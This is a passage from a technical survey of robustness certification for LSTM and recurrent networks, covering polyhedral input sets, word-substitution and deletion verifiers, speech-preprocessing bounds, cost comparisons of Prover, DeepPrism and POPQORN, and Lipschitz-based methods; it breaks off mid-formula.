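The split is a small case of linear programming duality. If non-negative multipliers $\lambda$ satisfy $A^\top\lambda = -s$, then $s \cdot d = -\lambda \cdot Ad \ge -\lambda \cdot b$ for every allowed $d$. The best multipliers give the exact minimum, and any others still give a sound bound. A verifier should therefore take its bound from the multipliers. If it stops early and uses $s \cdot d$ at the best point found so far, that value may exceed the true minimum and the certificate may be wrong.

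A linear function $s \cdot x$ on a bounded polyhedron reaches its minimum at a corner. If the input set is the convex hull of a few known points $v_1, \dots, v_K$, the verifier can skip the linear program and take the smallest of the values $s \cdot v_1, \dots, s \cdot v_K$.

The verifier also needs this minimization earlier, to find the intervals on which it places the planes. The extra constraints can therefore tighten the final bound and also narrow the rectangles under the gate products. But a layer of 32 units has 128 gate pre-activations and 32 cell states per time step, each with two interval ends, so it can require up to 320 linear programs per step, whereas a box needs only sums of absolute values. Several useful polyhedra have a shortcut.

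### Sensor drift and limits on total change

The error of a drifting sensor changes slowly. For $m$ readings we can write this as $|d_t| \le \varepsilon$ and $|d_t - d_{t-1}| \le \rho$, which takes $4m - 2$ inequalities. With $S_t = s_t + \dots + s_m$, the sum of the coefficients from reading $t$ onwards,

$$
\sum_{t=1}^m s_t d_t = S_1 d_1 + \sum_{t=2}^m S_t\,(d_t - d_{t-1}) \;\ge\; -\varepsilon\,|S_1| - \rho \sum_{t=2}^m |S_t|.
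$$

The first term on the right is the effect of a constant offset, and the second is the effect of the drift. For ten readings whose coefficients alternate between 1 and −1, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.02$, the formula gives −0.1 and the box gives −1.0. If all ten coefficients are 1, the formula gives −1.9, which is worse than the box's −1.0, because the formula does not apply the ±0.1 limit after the first reading. A verifier can compute both and keep the better one, or solve the linear program.

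In the motion-sensor experiment of Ryou and colleagues, the sensors took 50 readings per second and the classifier processed them in half-second windows. The input set was a box, so it included errors that jump between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ from one reading to the next. A drift constraint, which limits how much the error can change between consecutive readings, would exclude these jumps and might allow a larger certified radius for slow errors, without changing how the bounding planes are constructed.

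Limits on total change are also polyhedral. Suppose each value may change by at most $\varepsilon$ and the absolute changes may add up to at most $B$. The worst attack changes the values with the coefficients largest in absolute value. With coefficients 3, −4, 1 and 2, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $B = 0.2$, it changes the first two values by 0.1 each and lowers the bound by 0.7. Without the limit on total change, it would lower the bound by 1.0. POPQORN's norm ball with $p = 1$ already limits total change, but separately for each frame.

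### Rotations and other shared causes

When someone rotates an image, all its pixels change together because they depend on the same angle $\theta$. Each pixel follows a curve as the angle varies, and a verifier can enclose the curve between two lines:

$$
a_i\theta + b_i \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; a'_i\theta + b'_i.
$$

These inequalities define a polyhedron in the pixels and the angle $\theta$. Back-substitution then takes one more step than usual, replacing each pixel with one of its linear bounds in $\theta$, which leaves a function of $\theta$ alone. A box around the rotated images would also contain images in which each pixel is rotated by a different angle.

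Balunovic and colleagues certified image classifiers against such changes in 2019. An LSTM that reads an image in slices could start from the same kind of set. Changing the volume of a recording multiplies every sample by the same factor $1 + a$, which is linear in $a$, so the set needs no enclosure.

### Word substitutions

A text classifier represents each word as a vector, so an attacker who swaps a word for a synonym replaces one vector with another. The allowed vectors are separate points, and their convex hull is the smallest polyhedron that contains them.

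Suppose three interchangeable words have the vectors $(0.1, 0.1)$, $(0.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.5)$, and the linear bound has coefficients 1 and −1. The bound is 0, −0.1 and −0.1 at the three words, so its minimum over their hull is −0.1. The smallest box around the words has a corner at $(0.1, 0.5)$, where the bound falls to −0.4, although no word is near that corner. The hull also contains mixtures of words, which no attacker can type, but they don't change the minimum in this last step because a linear function reaches its minimum over the hull at one of the words.

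The difference can be large in realistic dimensions. Jia and colleagues started from pretrained word vectors with 300 numbers each and allowed at most eight substitutes per word, so the hull has at most nine corners, while a box around the same vectors can have $2^{300}$. They kept the box but trained an extra layer to move the word vectors so that the box fits the hull more closely. With the box placed after this layer, a convolutional network reached a certified fraction of 74.2% on test data. When they put the box around the pretrained vectors instead, with or without the layer after it, they could not train the network to a certified fraction above 52.2% on development data.

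Often the attacker may replace only a few words. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, minimize a linear bound over all sentences with at most $\delta$ replacements. Let $e(w)$ be the vector of word $w$, $s_i$ the coefficients on word $i$, and $G_{i,j}$ the lowest value over the first $i$ words when $j$ of them have changed. The last of these words has either stayed the same or changed, so

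$$
G_{i,j} = \min\Big( G_{i-1,j} + s_i \cdot e(w_i),\;\; G_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w \in \mathcal{S}(w_i)} s_i \cdot e(w) \Big),
$$

where $\mathcal{S}(w_i)$ contains the allowed substitutes. The answer is the smallest $G_{n,j}$ with $j \le \delta$. This equals the minimum over the convex hull of all allowed sentences, which may have billions of corners, and the computation never lists them. Because each word contributes separately to a linear bound, we can get the same result by computing how much each word's worst substitute lowers the bound and adding up the $\delta$ largest reductions.

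*DeepPrism*'s test on film reviews models a different threat, in which every number in a word vector can change by up to $\varepsilon$. Lin and colleagues justify this by arguing that similar words have nearby vectors. But such a certificate covers a synonym only if every entry in its vector is within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding entry in the original word's vector. *S-GBT* (2026) handles word substitutions differently, by bounding how an LSTM's output changes when two components of the input vary together, using the minimum and maximum over all inputs.

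### Words that disappear or repeat

Deleting a word moves every later word one frame earlier and shortens the sentence by one frame, so no set of vectors for a fixed number of frames can contain both the original sentence and the shortened one. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC, a verifier that handles such changes.

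The user describes the allowed changes as small programs. Each has a match function, which finds the places where it applies, and a replace function, which lists the possible results. A limit sets how often each program may apply. The language comes from an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). For example, suppose an attacker may change the phrase "to the movie" by deleting "to" or "the" once and replacing "movie" with "film" or "movies" once. Counting no change as an option, there are three choices for the deletion and three for the last word, which gives nine phrases. The language also covers insertions and swaps.

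To avoid running the LSTM on each phrase, ARC groups the LSTM's states by how many words of the original sentence the altered text has covered, how many words the LSTM has read, and which changes the attacker has used. If the attacker deletes one of the first two words, the LSTM has read either "to" or "the". ARC encloses both resulting states in a box and processes the next word once for the whole box. It also encloses "film" and "movies" in a box. The number of LSTM steps then grows linearly with the length of the sentence.

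ARC propagates intervals, so its states are boxes rather than general polyhedra. Merging can lose a lot of precision. If one phrase leads to a value between 1 and 2 and another to a value between 10 and 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni note that other shapes, such as zonotopes, could replace the boxes. For DeepPoly, the difficulty would be finding one pair of linear bounds for a merged state whose branches depend on different words.

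They tested ARC on the SST-2 film reviews. For small limits, they could also run the network on every allowed variant of a sentence, so the "robust" columns below are exact. All figures are percentages of the test sentences.

| Allowed changes | Standard training: certified | Standard training: robust | ARC training: certified | ARC training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deletions, 2 substitutions | 4.6 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
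| 2 duplications, 2 substitutions | 0.5 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| 2 deletions, 2 duplications | 1.2 | 65.2 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Here the gap between the percentage of sentences that are robust and the percentage that are certified comes entirely from loose bounds. The gap is 55 to 64 percentage points for the LSTM with standard training and 4 to 9 points for the LSTMs trained against ARC's bounds. That training lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 84.6% to between 80.2% and 82.6%.

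When the attacker could make up to five duplications and five substitutions, some sentences had about $10^{10}$ variants. ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set for a network trained against two duplications and two substitutions.

A shape more precise than a box can help most on networks that were not trained for verification with boxes. ASCC is a training method that uses convex hulls of word vectors but gives no certificates. It produced a bidirectional LSTM that was robust to two substitutions on 80.8% of the IMDB reviews tested, but ARC certified none of them.

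A comparison with POPQORN supports this. On 100 SST-2 sentences with up to three substitutions, POPQORN certified 28% for the LSTM with standard training, and ARC certified 5%. POPQORN used a cruder input set, a $p = 1$ ball large enough to reach the farthest synonym in every direction, so its advantage probably came from the linear relations it keeps inside the network. For the ARC-trained network, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN certified 22%, though POPQORN crashed on 45% of those sentences.

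The table separates changes with LSTM certificates from those for which we have only a way to minimize the linear bound, marked "expressible".

| Allowed change | How to minimize a linear bound | LSTM certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Each value within ±ε | Add up absolute coefficients | Ko and colleagues, Ryou and colleagues, Lin and colleagues |
| Total change within a frame | Find the largest absolute coefficient | Ko and colleagues |
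| Slow drift | Linear program, or the formula above | Expressible |
| Total change over the sequence, with a limit per value | Sort the coefficients | Expressible |
| Rotation of an image | Use lines in the angle | Expressible |
| Any number of word substitutions | Find the worst word at each position | Jia and colleagues, with boxes |
| At most δ word substitutions | Dynamic programming | Xu and colleagues, as listed by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni; ARC, with boxes |
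| Deletions and duplications | No set with a fixed number of frames | ARC, with boxes |

### How speech preprocessing creates a correlated set

For speech, Prover's input box lets every sample of the recording change independently, but the LSTM doesn't read the samples directly. For the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, Ryou and colleagues cut the recording into frames of 256 samples and convert each frame into ten numbers in four stages:

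1. An affine stage subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, fades the frame out towards its edges, and applies a Fourier transform, which splits the sound into frequencies. All three operations are linear, so one matrix can perform them. The transform's real and imaginary parts become separate variables.
2. The second stage squares each of these variables.
3. Another affine stage adds the two squares for each frequency to get its power, then combines neighbouring frequencies into ten bands spaced according to human hearing, the *Mel bands*.
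4. The last stage takes the logarithm of each band's energy.

A small ReLU layer then passes the result to the LSTM. The verifier treats the preprocessing as extra layers before the network, so back-substitution continues through the features to the samples. Since DeepPoly is exact for affine stages, only the square and the logarithm need new bounds.

For $y = x^2$ with $x$ between $l$ and $u$, the lines with the least area are

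$$
(l+u)\,x - \Big(\frac{l+u}{2}\Big)^2 \;\le\; x^2 \;\le\; (l+u)\,x - lu.
$$

The upper line is the chord through the two ends of the curve, and the lower one is the tangent at the midpoint. They are parallel, with a gap of $(u-l)^2/4$.

The lower line can fall below zero. On $[1, 5]$ it is $6x - 9$, which equals −3 at $x = 1$. This is a sound bound on the square, but the logarithm two stages later doesn't accept negative numbers. Ryou and colleagues therefore set a small positive threshold $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If the line would fall below $\delta$ on a positive interval, they replace it with the tangent that equals $\delta$ at the left end:

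$$
2tx - t^2, \qquad t = l + \sqrt{l^2 - \delta}.
$$

On $[1, 5]$, the new line is almost exactly $4x - 4$. It is still a tangent, so it stays below the curve, but it is looser at $x = 5$, where the square is 25 and the line reaches 16 instead of the previous line's 21. Negative intervals are handled symmetrically. The third stage only adds the squares with non-negative weights, so its lower bounds cannot become negative either.

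If the interval for $x$ includes zero, the printed lower bound is 0 and does not include the threshold. A band in which every variable's interval includes zero then has a lower bound of 0 on its energy, so the logarithm has no finite lower bound. This may reflect the real system, because noise that completely cancels a faint sound sends the logarithm to minus infinity. An implementation needs a minimum energy, and the classifier must use the same minimum, or the proof will apply to a different function from the one the classifier computes.

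For the logarithm on $[l, u]$ with $l > 0$, the bounds are

$$
\log l + \frac{x-l}{u-l}\log\frac{u}{l} \;\le\; \log x \;\le\; \frac{2x}{l+u} - 1 + \log\frac{l+u}{2}.
$$

The lower line is the chord. Ryou and colleagues describe the upper line as parallel to the chord and passing through the curve at the midpoint, but their formula gives the tangent at the midpoint, which is less steep than the chord. Only the tangent is a sound upper bound. On $[1, 5]$, the parallel line would be 0.019 below the logarithm at $x = 2.5$.

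The precision of these lines depends only on the ratio $u/l$. At the left end, the gap between them is 0.43 when $u = 5l$ and 0.001 when $u = 1.1l$. The same noise changes a quiet band by a larger factor than a loud one, so the quiet parts of a recording get the loosest bounds.

### Which relations the features share

Successive frames start 200 samples apart, so each shares its last 56 samples with the next. Back-substitution adds a shared sample's coefficients from both frames before taking the absolute value. If the coefficients are 3 and −2 and the sample can change by up to 0.1, the bound falls by 0.1, whereas it would fall by 0.5 if the two frames could change independently. The usual Hamming window weakens this effect because it multiplies the shared samples by factors between 0.08 and 0.44, compared with about 1 in the middle of the frame.

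The relations within a frame are probably more important, because all ten features depend on the same 256 samples. Neighbouring Mel bands also overlap. Suppose a sound has a single frequency with power $y^2$, where $y$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and it contributes to two bands with weights 0.2 and 0.8. The difference between the two log energies is always $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Separate intervals for the two log energies guarantee only that the difference is at least 0.98. Linear bounds for the square and the logarithm guarantee at least 1.36, because the terms in $y$ almost cancel.

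The Fourier transform also relates the noise's effects on different frequencies. Noise that strongly affects one frequency has to oscillate mostly at that frequency, so it can't affect all the others as strongly at the same time. The noise's total energy limits its combined effect across frequencies. If we ignore the fading and the subtraction in the first stage, a box around the transform's outputs for 256 samples permits about 200 times as much noise energy as any allowed noise has.

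### Decibels as amplitude ratios

The level of a signal is $20\log_{10}$ of its largest absolute sample, and the noise level is the difference between the levels of the noise and the recording. A noise level of $D$ decibels therefore allows every sample to change by

$$
\varepsilon = 10^{D/20} \max_i |s_i|,
$$

where $s_i$ are now the samples. Every 20 decibels correspond to a factor of 10. The last column of the table compares the noise with the rounding step of 16-bit audio, a common format with 65,536 possible values per sample, for a recording that uses the full range.

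| Noise level | Noise peak relative to recording peak | Largest change in 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|
| −70 dB | 1 / 3,162 | 10.4 |
| −80 dB | 1 / 10,000 | 3.3 |
| −90 dB | 1 / 31,623 | 1.04 |
| −100 dB | 1 / 100,000 | 0.33 |
| −110 dB | 1 / 316,228 | 0.10 |

On Google Speech Commands, Prover with learned weights certified 75% of the recordings at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. An attacker who has to supply 16-bit samples to the classifier can't make changes that small, because each sample can change only by whole steps. At −90 decibels, a one-step change is possible only if the recording uses nearly the full range. Certificates at −80 or −70 decibels are more informative about security, although the noise is still faint. The limit depends on the loudest sample in the recording, so the noise can be louder relative to the signal in quiet passages. In a passage whose peak is 1% of the recording's,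 noise at −80 decibels can reach 1% of the passage's peak.

### What intervals lose

Ryou and colleagues measured how much these relations help by replacing the linear bounds for the square and the logarithm with intervals. They used the single-plane version of Prover on spoken digits and left the rest of the verifier unchanged.

| Noise level | Certified with linear bounds | Certified with intervals |
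|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

Intervals lose 25 percentage points at the lower noise level and 50 at the higher one. An interval gives the exact range of a square or logarithm when its input's range is exact, so the loss comes from discarding relations between variables rather than from poor bounds on single operations. With intervals, the network receives a box of features, as if an attacker could alter each feature independently. The experiment changed the square and the logarithm together, so it can't show how much each contributes to the loss.

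## What does more precision cost, and how large a network can be certified?

Keeping linear relations through an LSTM takes computing time, which increases with each additional plane. We can count most of the work from the algorithm and compare the count with published running times.

### Counting the operations

With $m$ frames, $L$ layers and $n$ hidden units per layer, an LSTM contains $P = 3mnL$ gate products. Prover fits a lower and an upper plane to each product for every region it samples, so with $R$ regions it solves $2PR$ linear programs. Seven frames, one layer of 32 units and five regions (the whole rectangle and its four triangles) give 672 products and 6,720 programs. DeepPrism solves half as many because it finds both planes in one larger program.

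Back-substitution takes $m(m+1)/2$ passes in a network with one layer. With several layers, the cell at step $t$ in layer $l$ depends on all cells at the same or earlier steps in the same or lower layers, so the verifier needs

$$
\frac{m(m+1)}{2} \cdot \frac{L(L+1)}{2}
$$

passes through a cell. Each pass multiplies matrices whose sides grow with $n$, so its arithmetic grows roughly with $n^3$.

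If the verifier learns the weights of the candidate planes, it runs a separate search of up to 100 rounds for each wrong class. The intervals and planes stay fixed, so each round needs only one back-substitution of the margin and no new linear programs.

The table applies these counts to networks that Ryou and colleagues certified. The last two rows assume that the slices of the signal don't overlap, which gives about eight frames for a one-second recording and twelve for six seconds of motion data.

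| Network | Frames | Units × layers | Gate products | Programs, five regions | Passes | Most search rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest | 4 | 32 × 1 | 384 | 3,840 | 10 | 900 |
| MNIST, more frames | 7 | 32 × 1 | 672 | 6,720 | 28 | 900 |
| MNIST, deepest | 4 | 32 × 3 | 1,152 | 11,520 | 60 | 900 |
| Spoken digits | 15 | 32 × 2 | 2,880 | 28,800 | 360 | 900 |
| Speech commands | 8 | 50 × 2 | 2,400 | 24,000 | 108 | 3,400 |
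| Motion sensors | 12 | 256 × 4 | 36,864 | 368,640 | 780 | 500 |

### Where the time goes

Ryou and colleagues varied the number of frames, units and layers on MNIST, perturbing every frame by up to 0.01. Their times are for learned weights, and the last column gives the time per gate product.

| Frames | Units | Layers | Certified, single planes | Certified, learned weights | Time | Time per product |
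|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s | 38 ms |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s | 38 ms |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s | 37 ms |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s | 35 ms |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s | 34 ms |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s | 48 ms |

The time per product is almost constant except with seven frames, where more images fail and each failure uses all 100 rounds for at least one wrong class.

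Lin and colleagues timed single-plane Prover on the same six network shapes with newer hardware, and it took 3.6 to 4.0 milliseconds per product on all of them. Going from one layer to three multiplied the total time by 3.1. The number of products grows by about the same factor, while the number of passes grows sixfold, so most of the time on networks of this size goes into fitting planes. Plane fitting takes a smaller share of the time on longer sequences. On spoken digits, single-plane Prover took 22 seconds, or nearly 8 milliseconds per product, though audio preprocessing accounts for some of that.

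The number of classes matters mainly for the search for weights. With noise at −100 decibels, single-plane DeepPrism needed 15 seconds for a speech command and 21 for a spoken digit. With weights learned over four triangles, it needed 201 seconds for the command and 101 for the digit, partly because a command has 34 wrong classes to rule out and a digit has only nine. More commands also fail, which lengthens the search, although Prover stops at the first class it can't rule out. It could reach that point sooner by starting with the class that has the lowest single-plane bound.

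A more precise method isn't always slower. In the same MNIST experiments, RNN-Guard, which combines zonotopes with boxes, took about four times as long as single-plane Prover on every network and certified fewer images. RNN-Guard might be expected to run faster because zonotopes avoid repeated back-substitution, so the difference in speed may come from how well the developers optimized each program.

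### Prover and POPQORN

When Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on ten MNIST images, they also timed the whole search for the largest certified radius. On a network with seven frames and 32 units, with only the first frame perturbed, the average times per image were:

| Verifier | Time per image | Speed relative to POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | 2,160 s | 1 |
| Prover, learned weights | 348 s | 6.2 times |
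| Prover, single planes | 65 s | 33 times |

One run with learned weights on a network of this shape took 32 seconds in the size experiment, so 348 seconds is about the time eleven such runs would take.

The first frame is the most demanding because a perturbation there affects the gate products at all seven steps. If only the last frame changes, the verifier can compute the first six steps exactly and needs bounds only for the seventh.

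Both versions of Prover also certified larger radii than POPQORN for every frame, so here the extra precision came with a shorter running time. Ten images are too few to judge precision well, but a 33-fold difference in speed is too large to be due to chance. POPQORN would take 60 hours to process 100 images for the first frame alone, and Ryou and colleagues report that POPQORN doesn't scale to their speech classifiers.

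### Frames, layers and units

In the size experiment, adding frames reduces the certified fraction more than any other change, both with learned weights and with single planes. The comparison is fairly well controlled because the networks with four and seven frames take the same 784 pixels as input.

Adding layers lowers the certified fraction only with single planes. With learned weights, the fraction rises slightly from one layer to three. Ryou and colleagues suggest that a deeper network gives the search more weights to adjust, and so more ways to find a proof. This could explain why depth reduces the certified fraction less with learned weights than with single planes, but not why the fraction rises. The rise may be chance, since each network was tested on only 100 images, or the networks may differ in their real robustness.

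The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that learned weights can compensate for depth only when perturbations are small. With planes from four triangles, DeepPrism certified 88%, 90% and 92% of the images for one, two and three layers at a radius of 0.011. At 0.017, it certified 38%, 45% and 24%.

Wider layers take longer to verify, but at a radius of 0.017 the certified fraction rose with width, from 38% with 32 units to 50% with 64 and 66% with 128. Neither group attacked these networks, so we don't know whether the wider ones are more robust or only easier to bound.

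### Motion data and speech

The largest LSTM that Ryou and colleagues certified recognizes six human activities from motion-sensor data. It has four layers of 256 units and 88% test accuracy. If its inputs had twelve frames, it would contain 24 times as many gate products as their largest MNIST network.

The running times make twelve frames per input doubtful. Ryou and colleagues report that the motion network took less time than the spoken-digit classifier because it has fewer classes. But checking five wrong classes instead of nine can save less than half of the search, and it doesn't reduce the number of linear programs. With twelve frames, the motion network would have about 13 times as many products as the digit classifier. At the 35 milliseconds per product seen on MNIST, one input would take over 20 minutes. Perhaps most inputs had only a few frames. The experiment shows that Prover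 can handle wide and deep LSTMs, but it's weak evidence about long sequences.

The speech-command classifier is much smaller, with two layers of 50 units, and classifies 80% of the test recordings correctly. Prover certified 46% of the correctly classified recordings it tested at −100 decibels, a very low noise level. This means that about 37% of all test recordings are probably both correctly classified and certified at that level.

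### Text recognition in photographs

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) used Prover's method as one component of a larger verifier for systems that read words in photographs, such as those on shop signs. In these systems, a small network first straightens the text, a convolutional network turns the image into a sequence of features, an LSTM processes the sequence, and a *decoder* produces the letters.

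They tested two decoders. One, CTC, labels each frame, then merges repeated labels and removes blanks, so "hh-ii" becomes "hi". The other uses a second LSTM with attention to select the relevant features for each letter. They compared both systems with a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and predicts all letters in parallel without an LSTM. The LSTM systems had about 500,000 parameters each and the transformer about 700,000.

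A certificate has to cover the whole word, so the verifier checks every frame against more than 40 possible labels. In the CTC system, a frame's label can change without changing the word, so the verifier also lists the labels that its bounds allow for each frame and checks whether every combination gives the same text. At most three labels in one frame can leave the text unchanged, so the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a fourth possible label for a frame. Shao and colleagues found that the lists usually get longer quickly along the sequence, as the LSTM bounds lose precision.

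The table averages the certified fractions over six datasets. For each dataset, the fraction is computed on the first 200 images that the system classified correctly.

| Largest change per pixel value | LSTM with CTC | LSTM with attention | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| 0.003 | 72.7% | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| 0.005 | 39.5% | 29.3% | 55.4% |
| 0.010 | – | – | 25.8% |
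| Average time per image | 49 s | 92 s | 14 s |

The CTC system matches the transformer up to a change of 0.003 and then falls behind. Shao and colleagues attribute the faster decline to the gate products and the depth of the unrolled LSTM. Their results by word length support this. For both LSTM systems, the certified fraction drops sharply once the predicted word has more than nine letters, and the attention system does poorly on words of eleven or more. The transformer declines less because longer words don't make it deeper. Some of the gap may still reflect real differences in robustness.

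All three systems were trained on images altered by an attack, which raises the certified fraction considerably. They are also small for this task. The published pretrained transformers were too large to certify, and practical LSTM systems often have several bidirectional layers, which read the sequence in both directions. Shao and colleagues consider such systems extremely challenging, perhaps infeasible, for current methods.

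### What finer regions add

Lin and colleagues gave the search more candidate planes to combine by dividing the rectangle under each gate product into triangles or into 2, 4, 9 or 16 smaller rectangles. They computed a pair of planes for each part and another pair for the whole rectangle. The table gives the certified fractions on MNIST at a radius of 0.020.

| Network | 4 triangles | 4 rectangles | 9 rectangles | 16 rectangles |
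|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 frames, 32 units, 1 layer | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 4 frames, 32 units, 2 layers | 20% | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| 4 frames, 32 units, 3 layers | 9% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 frames, 64 units, 1 layer | 25% | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| 4 frames, 128 units, 1 layer | 27% | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| 7 frames, 32 units, 1 layer | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Using 16 rectangles instead of 4 raises the share of images certified by ten percentage points on the two-layer network but does not change it on the smallest one. The 77% of images that remain uncertified on the smallest network may not be robust at this radius, or the convex relaxation barrier may prevent a certificate however finely the verifier divides the rectangle. Attacking those images could show how many are not robust.

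The two-layer network is also unusual because, at this radius, DeepPrism certified far more images for it than for the networks with one or three layers. Lin and colleagues print its results in the main text and the other five MNIST tables in the appendix, so the main text shows the case in which finer rectangles help most.

How the verifier divides the rectangle can matter more than the number of parts. On the two-layer network, dividing it into four rectangles certified 54% of the images, while four triangles certified only 20% with the same number of linear programs. At a radius of 0.014, halving the rectangle in one direction certified 54%, and halving it in the other certified 86%. Ryou and colleagues found that triangles worked best in their tests. Neither group explains the difference, and a good division may depend on the network.

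### Repeated running times

Some of the running times can't be right. The two-layer network's six times for nine rectangles, one per radius, match the three-layer network's times for four rectangles to the hundredth of a second. The two-layer network's six times for 16 rectangles are also identical to the 128-unit network's times for four rectangles. The certified fractions differ, so only the times seem to have been copied.

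The errors appear to be in the two-layer table, because its times don't fit the pattern in the other tables. On the other five networks at a radius of 0.005, nine rectangles took 1.9 to 2.2 times as long as four, and 16 rectangles took 2.5 to 2.6 times as long as four. For the two-layer network, the printed ratios are 1.5 and 2.0. A one-layer network with 64 units has the same number of gate products and took almost the same time with four rectangles. It took 40 seconds with nine rectangles and 48 with 16. The true times for the two-layer network are probably close to these, well above the printed 28 and 38 seconds.

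Two other columns also look odd. On the smallest network, a division into two triangles took 3.8 seconds along one diagonal and 16.7 seconds along the other, though both divisions need the same number of programs. The three-layer network has a similar difference, but the two-layer network has none. Other jobs on the same computer could explain these differences.

### The price of an additional certificate

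In the speech and text tables, the times for finer regions don't repeat this way. If the printed times are averages per input, we can calculate the extra computation per additional certificate. The last column compares the 16-rectangle version of DeepPrism to the single-plane version.

| Task | Single planes | 4 rectangles | 16 rectangles | Extra time per additional certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
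| Speech commands, −100 dB | 46%, 15 s | 55%, 206 s | 67%, 458 s | 35 minutes |
| Speech commands, −80 dB | 3%, 15 s | 4%, 304 s | 6%, 682 s | 6 hours |
| Spoken digits, −80 dB | 72%, 21 s | 81%, 133 s | 85%, 292 s | 35 minutes |
| Film reviews, radius 0.11 | 16%, 23 s | 39%, 114 s | 54%, 273 s | 11 minutes |

Finer regions are most worthwhile on film reviews, where they more than triple the certified fraction. On speech commands at −80 decibels, they raise it by three percentage points but take about 45 times as much computation. The six-hour estimate is rough because it is based on so few recordings.

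Trying single planes first would guard against a poor search for the weights, and it can also avoid much of this computing time. On spoken digits at −80 decibels, single planes fail on 28% of the inputs. If the verifier used 16 rectangles only on those, the average time would be about $21 + 0.28 \times 292 \approx 103$ seconds. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because these inputs take longer than average. On speech commands at the same noise level, this approach would save almost no time, because single planes fail on 97% of the inputs.

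Dividing the region more finely also doesn't guarantee more certificates. On speech commands at −90 decibels, the verifier certified 35% with two rectangles, 29% with four and 30% with sixteen. This can happen because the larger sets of planes don't contain the planes from the two halves.

### Sequences too long to unroll

Every method so far unrolls the network, so the computation required grows with sequence length. For a signal with no fixed length, a verifier needs a bound that holds for any number of steps.

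One way to get it is to find an *invariant*, a set that contains the initial state and that no allowed input can make the state leave. For example, the network with one hidden unit from the section on back-substitution has the update $h^{(t)} = \tanh(h^{(t-1)} + x^{(t)})$, with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. If $|h^{(t-1)}| \le 0.89$, then $|h^{(t)}| \le \tanh(1.39) \approx 0.883$. Since the state starts at zero, it stays within ±0.89 forever, and the proof needs only this one step. Ryou and colleagues describe a method by Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) that finds invariants automatically with a binary search, but it covers only plain recurrent networks, not LSTMs. An invariant that stays the same at every step also has to allow for every possible frame, so it can be much too wide to certify one recording.

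### Bounding sensitivity with semidefinite programming

A second approach bounds the network's *Lipschitz constant*, a number $K$ such that the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input, both measured as Euclidean lengths. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) computes upper bounds on $K$ for plain recurrent networks with tanh activations.

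Their method compares two runs of the unrolled network. If the pre-activation of a unit differs by $\Delta v$ between the runs, its output differs by some $\Delta h$ with the same sign and no greater size, because the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1. Hence

$$
\Delta h\,(\Delta v - \Delta h) \ge 0.
$$

Let $\Delta u$ be the change in all frames and the initial state together, and $\Delta y$ the change in the output. The method looks for the smallest $\rho$ and for positive multipliers $\tau_k$, one per unit and time step, such that

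$$
\lVert \Delta y \rVert_2^2 - \rho\, \lVert \Delta u \rVert_2^2 + \sum_k \tau_k\, \Delta h_k\,(\Delta v_k - \Delta h_k) \le 0
$$

for all values of the differences. In two real runs the sum can't be negative, so $\lVert \Delta y \rVert_2^2 \le \rho \lVert \Delta u \rVert_2^2$, and $K = \sqrt{\rho}$ is a valid constant. Finding $\rho$ is a *semidefinite program*, an optimization problem in which a matrix must have no positive (or no negative) eigenvalues. The matrix grows with the sequence. For 100 steps, three inputs and 32 hidden units, it would have 3,532 rows and columns.

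Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. They compared their upper bound on each network's sensitivity with the largest sensitivity that a gradient search found. The bound was within 1% of the search result for a single step and about 30% higher for long sequences of up to 100 steps. The true maximum lies between the two values, so the bound is at most about 30% too high. Sampling ten million random pairs of inputs gave lower values than the gradient search, especially for long sequences, and so underestimated the networks' sensitivity.

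The same constant can also certify a classifier, although these networks aren't classifiers. A margin is the difference between two scores, and it changes by at most $\sqrt2\,K$ times the change in the input. A user needs to compute $K$ only once for a given sequence length. Checking an input then takes one ordinary run of the network, compared with seconds or minutes for Prover. But $K$ has to cover the most sensitive input anywhere, while Prover fits its planes to the neighbourhood of one input. And if each of 100 frames may change by $\varepsilon$, the total change can reach $10\varepsilon$, even if $K$ stops growing with sequence length.

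The training also kept the recurrent weights small enough for the effect of old inputs to fade, a restriction that a standard LSTM doesn't have. The inequality above also doesn't apply to a standard LSTM's gate products, because the slope of $\sigma(x)\,y$ in $x$ depends on $y$.

### Networks that forget old perturbations

If each step shrinks the difference between two states, a bound for all lengths follows from a short calculation. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, consider networks in which one step multiplies any difference between states by at most $\lambda < 1$, and in which changing a frame by $\varepsilon$ adds at most $\kappa\varepsilon$. After any number of steps, the states then differ by at most

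$$
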